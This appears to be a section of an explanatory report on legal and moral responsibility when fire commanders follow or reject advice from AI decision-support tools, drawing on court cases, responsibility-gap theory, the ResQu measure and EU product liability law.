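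UL Solutions, a safety testing company, has an outline called UL 3115 for investigating the safety of AI products. It covers a product's intended use, where people need to oversee it, how to identify risks and manage unintended outcomes, and how to protect data. Johnson and Marshall, who work for the company, recommend it to fire service leaders as a reference point but acknowledge that it was not written specifically for them. A chief could use it to prepare questions for a vendor but would still have to decide how many missed flashovers or false alarms are acceptable.

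Johnson and Marshall also cite an NFPA survey in which 95 per cent of respondents saw a purpose for AI in at least some day-to-day work in the skilled trades. The result reflects opinion about the trades in general, not an NFPA position on incident command.

None of the American or British provisions described above clearly prevents a service from connecting a flashover forecast to its evacuation signal. The service would have to set its own limits, such as a minimum accuracy at real fires in each type of room, and could make them a condition of the purchase contract.

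## Who answers when an AI-supported decision goes wrong?

If firefighters die after their commander follows or rejects an AI tool's advice, the commander, the fire service and the tool's developer may all have to answer for it, each for different things and to different people. The best-known court cases about fire commanders predate these tools, so predicting how a court would treat AI advice takes some inference.

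### Four kinds of responsibility

Someone who asks who was "responsible" for a death at a fire could be asking any of four questions.

| Kind | The question | Who decides | Who usually bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral blame | Did someone act wrongly? | Families, colleagues, the public | Individuals, perhaps organisations |
| Professional discipline | Did an officer fall short of the job's standards? | The employer | The officer |
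| Criminal liability | Did someone commit an offence? | A criminal court | The officer or the service |
| Civil liability | Does someone owe compensation? | A civil court | Usually the service, sometimes a manufacturer |

The answers can differ for the same fire. An officer may lose a command role without having committed a crime, and a service may owe millions for an honest mistake.

Devitt (2022), who writes about civilians harmed by military teams of people and AI, sets out when a person deserves moral blame. The person's action must have been faulty and must have caused the harm or contributed significantly to it. An action is faulty if the person intended the harm, foresaw it and did nothing to prevent it (recklessness), or never considered that it was likely (negligence). The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide.

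These last conditions are close to the tests of real control, so a commander who had no time or no information has at least a partial excuse. Devitt does not excuse people who kept themselves uninformed. For example, a commander who skipped the training on a flashover tool could not fairly plead ignorance of its weakness in closed bedrooms.

### Blame for following and blame for refusing

A commander who receives a flashover warning can face blame whether the crew leaves or stays.

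| What the commander did | How it turned out | The likely accusation | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrew the crew | The warning was false and an occupant died | Abandoned a rescue because of a machine | The service had told commanders to act on such warnings |
| Kept the crew inside | The warning was right and a firefighter died | Ignored a warning on the screen | A searcher had just heard a child |
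| Withdrew the crew | The warning was right | None | |
| Kept the crew inside | The warning was false | None | |

The same problem arises if the tool gives no warning and the room flashes over, because critics may then say that the commander relied too much on the tool.

Inquiries are usually held after someone is harmed, so they examine a misleading sample of these decisions. The illustrative alarm described earlier gave 116 warnings in 1,000 checks, and 18 of them were correct. A commander who ignored every warning would be right 98 times, and nobody would ask why. Any of the other 18 could lead to a death and an inquiry, with a log showing that the warning was on the screen. A commander who obeyed every warning would order 98 needless withdrawals, most of which would harm nobody and draw no legal scrutiny.

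Commanders who think mainly about their own legal position will therefore tend to obey a warning to leave. This may often be right, because leaving can be worthwhile even when most warnings are false. But if a searcher has just heard a child, staying may be better, and a commander worried about the log might still withdraw the crew.

Some of the Rotterdam staff feared being blamed for following advice, while some of the trauma doctors feared being blamed for rejecting it. Mastrianni and colleagues recommend that organisations adopting decision-support tools have clear policies on decision makers' responsibility and liability. A fire service could promise in its policy to judge officers on what they knew at the time, and to treat a reasoned refusal of advice no more harshly than a reasoned acceptance. That would help officers in disciplinary cases, but it would not bind a prosecutor or a court.

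### The Atherstone-on-Stour prosecutions

On 2 November 2007, a crew of four firefighters in breathing apparatus went into a burning warehouse at Atherstone-on-Stour in Warwickshire. Three died in the fire and the fourth died later in hospital. Prosecutors charged three officers with gross negligence manslaughter, which in English law means causing a death through an exceptionally bad breach of a duty of care.

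The charges covered both sending the crew in and leaving it there. According to the Birmingham Post, the Crown alleged that Adrian Ashley had exposed the crew to a substantial risk to life when nobody else's life was in danger. It alleged that Timothy Woodward, the other incident commander, had failed to end the deployment.

A jury acquitted both men in 2012 after six weeks of evidence. The judge had already directed the acquittal of the third officer, Paul Simmons, as BBC News reported in *Fire officers cleared over Atherstone warehouse deaths*.

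Warwickshire County Council, which ran the fire service, pleaded guilty to failing to ensure its employees' health and safety. It disputed some of the prosecution's facts, so the judge held a separate hearing to settle them, according to SHP's *Council fined £30,000 over four fire-fighter deaths* (2012).

The Independent's *Council fined £30,000 for 2007 warehouse blaze that left four firefighters dead* reports that the judge, Mr Justice MacDuff, said the officers had been right to send crews in. With one exception, the prosecution's own witnesses had supported that decision, and the judge said parts of the main prosecution expert's evidence had not been "fair or balanced". The fine reflected poor records and gaps in the information given to crews. The lack of a card describing the warehouse's risks might have contributed to the deaths, but he gave this little weight beside the other causes.

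An AI tool could have changed this trial even if it had no effect at the fire. The defence benefited from firefighters who had been there and thought the decision reasonable. If a log had shown that software recommended withdrawal 20 minutes before the crew got into trouble, prosecutors would have had precise and apparently neutral evidence against the officers. Jurors would have needed to know how often the software gave the same advice at fires where nothing went wrong.

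The officers were acquitted, but they waited four and a half years from the fire to the verdict, and the police investigation cost £4.6 million. Warwickshire's chief fire officer told reporters that the three had been "treated like common criminals". The Fire Brigades Union said it was the first time that firefighters at an incident had been accused of manslaughter over their colleagues' deaths.

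### The Thirtymile Fire

On 10 July 2001, a wildfire killed four firefighters, aged 18 to 30, in a canyon in Washington State. Their incident commander, Ellreese Daniels of the US Forest Service, had resumed fighting the fire after failing to control it earlier that day, and the fire cut off the road out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firefighter takes plea in ’01 deaths*, a Forest Service investigation found that fire bosses had ignored signs of danger and underestimated the fire.

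Federal prosecutors charged Daniels with four counts of involuntary manslaughter and seven of making false statements to investigators. They dropped the manslaughter charges when he pleaded guilty to two misdemeanour counts of making false statements, Wildfire Today reported. He had said he did not remember talking to the crews of two fire engines that were supposed to check in with him. He had also claimed that he ordered the four firefighters down from the rocks where they later died. He had never given that order, so his claim in effect blamed them for disobeying it.

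Daniels received three years' probation, including three months in jail with work release, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Thirtymile fire commander gets three-month jail term*. The judge said the sentence was for lying to the investigation and told Daniels he did not think Daniels had caused the deaths. The Forest Service barred him from all firefighting roles but kept him on as a seasonal supply warehouse worker.

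Criminal and professional responsibility therefore had different results for Daniels. No court convicted him of the deaths, but his employer ended his career as a firefighter. The mother of one victim told the court that she felt cheated because there had been no trial. The father of another said he wanted the system healed, and that officials who put their employees in harm's way should not be above the law.

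Better records might have exposed the false claim about the order sooner. Radio recordings can show whether a commander gave an order by radio, but the commander may also have shouted or signalled to a nearby crew.

### The sprinklers at Basingstoke

A 1990 fire in Basingstoke, England, shows what can happen when an officer overrides a working automatic system. According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Capital & Counties Plc v Hampshire County Council* (1997), the fire started in the roof of a modern office building, and the sprinklers came on at 10:23. At 10:50, before the crews had found the seat of the fire, Station Officer Mitchell ordered the sprinklers off. The fire went out of control and spread to two other blocks. By the time the crews turned the sprinklers back on, the fire had destroyed much of the system, and by 12:10 the building was a total loss.

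The Independent reported that officers believed the sprinklers were hampering their efforts to reach and fight the fire. But the accepted rule is to leave sprinklers on until the fire is definitely out. The trial judge found the order to turn them off negligent under the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of people in the same profession would have supported the decision. The damage from turning the sprinklers off came to about £16 million, including interest. The claim was against the county council as the fire authority, not against Mitchell.

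The Court of Appeal upheld the authority's liability, but on narrow grounds. It held that:

- a fire brigade has no duty under the common law (law made by judges) to answer a call for help;
- it does not take on a duty of care to a building's owner by attending and fighting the fire, even when its senior officer takes control;
- it is liable if its own negligent action creates a danger or makes the existing one worse.

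The authority argued that the building might have burned down even if the brigade had never come. The court replied that the authority had to prove this and could not. The court also said that people who do difficult work under stress have no general immunity from negligence claims.

Two other claims failed in the same judgment. In London, crews had left after an explosion without inspecting a neighbouring yard where burning debris had fallen, and the premises caught fire that evening. In West Yorkshire, a church alleged that four of the seven hydrants around its burning chapel had not worked and that crews had found the other three too late or not at all. Neither brigade had made the danger worse by its own action.

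This distinction would matter for AI advice. If a tool wrongly recommended turning off the sprinklers and the commander did so, the fire authority could be liable for the extra damage, much as it was at Basingstoke, because the commander would still have turned them off. If a tool correctly recommended fetching water from a second source and the commander ignored it, the building's owner would probably have no claim, since the brigade would only have failed to help. For damage to property in England, following bad advice therefore looks legally riskier than ignoring good advice.

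The same reasoning does not protect a service whose own firefighters are hurt, because an employer has duties to its staff. Warwickshire was convicted of failing in one of those duties. If a commander ignored a correct flashover warning and a firefighter died, the service could not defend itself by arguing that it had merely failed to help.

The Bolam test also lets the standard change as practice changes. Few officers today would think a colleague negligent for ignoring an AI forecast. If most services came to rely on a well-tested alarm, ignoring it without a reason could become negligent, just as it was negligent to turn off the sprinklers in 1990. Adopting a tool too early could also be negligent, because other officers may say that nobody competent would have trusted it.

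One of the trial judges, Mr Justice Rougier, warned that wider liability could lead to "defensive fire-fighting", in which officers act to avoid accusations. His example was an officer afraid of leaving a scene too early. With AI, a commander might follow a recommendation because doing so will look better on file.

### Too little blame, or too much?

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases in which a machine's output leads to harm and no person seems fairly answerable for it. The discussion goes back to Andreas Matthias's 2004 paper on learning machines. Douer and Meyer (2019) write in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that the gap arises mainly because neither developers nor users can fully predict or control such systems.

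A responsibility gap might arise when a flashover model trained on simulated fires misjudges a closed bedroom. Its developers may not have foreseen the failure, the chief may have bought the tool after sensible checks, and the commander may have had five seconds to decide. Each of them could then point to something they could not have known or done.

One reply is that people can be at fault for relying on a machine whose mistakes they can't predict, particularly when lives depend on it. This is convincing once testing has revealed the problem. P-Flash missed most flashovers in real bedroom fires, so anyone who read those results could foresee it happening again. The reply is less convincing for a failure that careful testing would not have found.

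Another reply is that an organisation can be responsible even when no individual is. Devitt draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armed forces often dismiss civilian deaths as accidents, or blame a few bad soldiers, when the deaths result from the institution's own rules and procedures. Similarly, one missed flashover may look like bad luck, but repeated misses in bedrooms would point to a problem with how the service chose and used the tool. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame, but a fire service can still admit the mistake, compensate people and stop using the tool.

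It is also possible that nobody deserves blame, with or without AI. Mr Justice MacDuff called the Atherstone deaths, which involved no AI, a "dreadful accident" with a whole host of causes. But a fire service could easily misuse this point to avoid examining its own decisions.

Madeleine Clare Elish, an American anthropologist, described the opposite danger, which she calls a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people behind it. Devitt expects this to happen in war because the public will want to hold someone accountable and the operator is the easiest person to identify. The people who created, deployed and maintained the system may face much less scrutiny.

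A commander who had five seconds to veto an automatic evacuation signal, and didn't, would formally have allowed the withdrawal. But the software's designers would have chosen the threshold that triggered the signal, and the fire service would have chosen the length of the countdown.

The court cases are somewhat reassuring. Neither the Atherstone jury nor the Thirtymile judge held the commander responsible for the deaths just because he was in charge. But Ashley, Woodward and Simmons still went through years of investigation, and the Himeji survey about self-driving ambulances showed that people also assign blame outside the courts.

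Protecting commanders from all blame for AI-supported decisions would also be a mistake. A commander who had time to check a recommendation and good reason to doubt it, but followed it anyway, made a real choice. It is fairer to base blame on how much control the person had, although it may not be possible to measure that control.

### A measure of the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a number between 0 and 1 for a person's causal responsibility. It compares how unpredictable the person's actions are before and after one knows what the machine advised. For a simple alarm, the formula is:

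Responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X)

*X* is the commander's action, here withdrawing or staying, and *Y* is the machine's output, here alarm or silence. *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. H(X) is the uncertainty about what the commander will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the machine's output is known. The ratio H(X|Y)/H(X) is 1 if the output gives no information about the action and 0 if the action can be predicted from it with certainty.

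The 2019 paper also contains a second form of the formula, with H(X,Y) − H(X) in the numerator. This must be an error, because H(X|Y) equals H(X,Y) − H(Y).

Suppose the alarm sounds at half of all checks. The commander withdraws the crew after 95 per cent of alarms and leaves it inside after 95 per cent of silences. Overall, the commander withdraws half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The remaining uncertainty is:

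H(X|Y) = −(0.95 × log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 × log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits

The commander's share is therefore about 0.29. It rises quickly if the commander departs from the alarm more often.

| How often the commander does what the alarm indicates | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 95% | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 70% | 0.88 |
| 50% | 1 |

The result also depends on how often the alarm sounds. With the illustrative alarm, which gives 116 warnings in 1,000 checks, a commander who followed it 95 per cent of the time would have a share of about 0.46. The commander would be no more independent than before, but withdrawals would be rarer, so there would be less uncertainty about his or her actions even before the alarm is considered.

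For the 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer tested the model in two laboratory experiments. In the second, 30 students judged whether items were defective from the length of rectangles, helped by a classifier that showed a red or green signal. The students could not tell the items apart very well, while the classifier was right 87 per cent of the time. If they had used it as well as possible, their share of responsibility would have been 12 per cent. It was 43 per cent, because they overrated their own ability and overruled the classifier too often.

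They also used a more cautious classifier, which caught almost every defective item but wrongly flagged 65 per cent of the good ones. The students' share rose to 85 per cent; the prediction was 73 per cent. If a fire service set its flashover alarm to miss almost nothing, its commanders would also have more to decide, because many of the warnings would be false.

This evidence comes from conditions very unlike those at a fire. The model assumes that people know how good the machine is and that conditions stay the same, and it does not account for time. A later paper, *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), still calls the work an initial step.

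More fundamentally, statistical influence isn't the same as blame. A commander who ignores the alarm and tosses a coin scores 1, the highest possible, but is unfit for the job. One who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates is just as bad, but scores 0. A third checks every warning against the crew's reports and nearly always agrees with it. This commander's low score would imply that they hardly mattered, even though the crew was lucky to have someone so careful.

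The measure is also an average over many decisions, while an inquiry usually has to explain one. A commander who follows the alarm 95 per cent of the time may still have thought hard about the one warning where the decision led to a death. The formula treats the alarm as fixed, so it leaves out the people who chose its threshold.

It could still be useful before anyone gets hurt, because a service could calculate the share from training exercise logs. If the share was near zero and commanders said they had no time to check the warnings, the service should stop describing the arrangement as human control.

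### What the developer answers for

Someone injured by faulty software would normally have to prove that the company was careless, which is hard to do from outside the company. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) removes that requirement for many claims in the EU. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, so two similar tools could fall under different laws for some years.

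The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, even when the supplier provides it as an online service. The claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider an AI system's ability to keep learning after release.

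A flashover alarm that misses one flashover in ten is not automatically defective by this test. If the developer disclosed that rate and the alarm matched it at real fires, a court might decide that nobody was entitled to expect more. A developer who advertised the alarm's accuracy in simulations but left out its failures in bedrooms would have a much weaker defence.

Some of the directive's other rules would matter a good deal after a fire:

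- Courts can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the developer proves otherwise, as Cutajar (2026) explains in *Defective By Design*.
- A developer can't escape by arguing that the defect appeared after the sale if it came from a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).
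- A company that builds free, non-commercial software into a commercial product can be liable for it. That could apply to a vendor who used a free research model in a command display.
- Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it back on the market counts as its manufacturer. It is less clear whether this would cover a fire service that retrained a model on its own housing stock and used it only itself.

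Only individuals can claim under the directive. An injured firefighter or occupant could use it, but the businesses that lost their offices at Basingstoke could not have.

Causation may be the hardest thing to prove when a tool only advises. The developer can argue that the commander's decision, not the forecast, caused a death. That argument sounds stronger the more firmly a contract or on-screen notice states that the commander has the final say. Keeping a human in charge can therefore help the developer shift blame to the commander, even when the commander had no realistic way of spotting the error.

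The directive does not cover claims that a person or organisation used AI carelessly. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in the second half of 2025, so national laws still govern such claims, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) notes in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*.

EU countries also have to put the product liability rules into their own law, and many have been slow. By June 2026, about a third had published drafts and only Hungary had passed its law, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had still not published a draft in early December, days before the deadline.

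In the UK, the Law Commission opened a consultation in October 2026 on treating software and AI as products under the country's strict liability rules. It expects to report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate.

### What the fire service answers for

The service makes most of the choices that determine whether a commander can use a tool well, including which tool to buy, where to set the alarm, how to train officers and whether to give the commander an assistant. In English law, it is also generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, which is why Hampshire's fire authority paid for Mitchell's order.

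An Irish case shows that a service can also be held responsible for its systems. Two firefighters died in a disused ink factory in Bray in September 2007. A court later fined Wicklow County Council €355,000 for health and safety offences and ordered it to pay nearly €96,000 in costs. The judge called the fire station's watch room system "antiquated, inefficient and flawed", according to The Irish Times' *Wicklow County Council fined over deaths of two Bray firefighters*. The Irish Examiner's *Council must pay €450k over deaths of two firefighters* reports that the council had pleaded guilty to three charges and that prosecutors withdrew another, which alleged that a breach had caused the deaths.

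The councils in Bray and Atherstone were both punished for unsafe arrangements without a finding that these were a main cause of the deaths. A service could similarly be at fault for introducing an alarm without training anyone to use it, even if the alarm made no difference at a fatal fire. The watch room case suggests that keeping an old system can also be a fault. A service that rejected a proven air-monitoring tool might one day have to explain why, so chiefs, like commanders, face some risk of blame whichever way they decide.

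These liabilities are separate from a service's duties under the EU AI Act to assign overseers who have the training and real authority to do the job. Still, a service that neglected those duties would find it harder to put all the blame on the commander.

### What an inquiry would need to know

To judge an AI-supported decision fairly, investigators need to reconstruct what the commander could have known at the time. The final state of the screen is not enough. They would need:

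- the version of the software in use, its settings and any later updates;
- the sensor readings it received, including which detectors had failed;
- what the screen showed, from moment to moment, and any alert the commander acknowledged;
- the original radio recordings as well as any automatic transcript;
- the tool's known error rates and its record of false alarms in that service;
- the commander's training and the service's written policy on departing from advice.

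The display's clock and the radio recorder's have to agree. If the display's clock were six seconds slow, an order given just before a warning appeared could look like a response to it. The display's log also shows what was on the screen but not whether the commander was looking at it.

The incident report is the commander's own contribution to this record, and software can now write much of it. Varone (2026), a lawyer and former deputy assistant fire chief, explains in *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers* why this could cause trouble in American courts. Varone points out that a report is valuable because its author saw the events and wrote them down while they were fresh.

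Courts normally restrict hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof that what it says is true. Fire reports can still be admitted as business records if someone with firsthand knowledge made them at about the time of the incident. If a firefighter has forgotten important details, a lawyer may be able to have the report read aloud in court if it was accurate when written. A witness who needs only a reminder can look at the report before testifying.

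If AI wrote part of the narrative, the other side can ask whether it reflects the firefighter's memory or the software's reconstruction. Varone expects this question in criminal and civil cases and in disciplinary hearings. He accepts using the software to correct grammar, put events in a clear order and prompt for missing details, such as when the crew took an action. But the facts must come from the person who was there, and that person must check the final text.

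Checking the report may not be enough if it draws on the same data as the command display. If a transcription error makes the display show a crew on the wrong floor, software that drafts the report from the display's log will repeat the error. An investigator would then find two records that agree but are both wrong. A tired officer reading the draft the next morning might accept it, and could even come to remember the fire that way.

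A safer method is to record the commander's account before showing them the logs or an AI draft. Investigators can then compare the two and keep both versions, including any corrections. Where they differ, the commander may have forgotten something, or may never have seen a warning recorded in the log.
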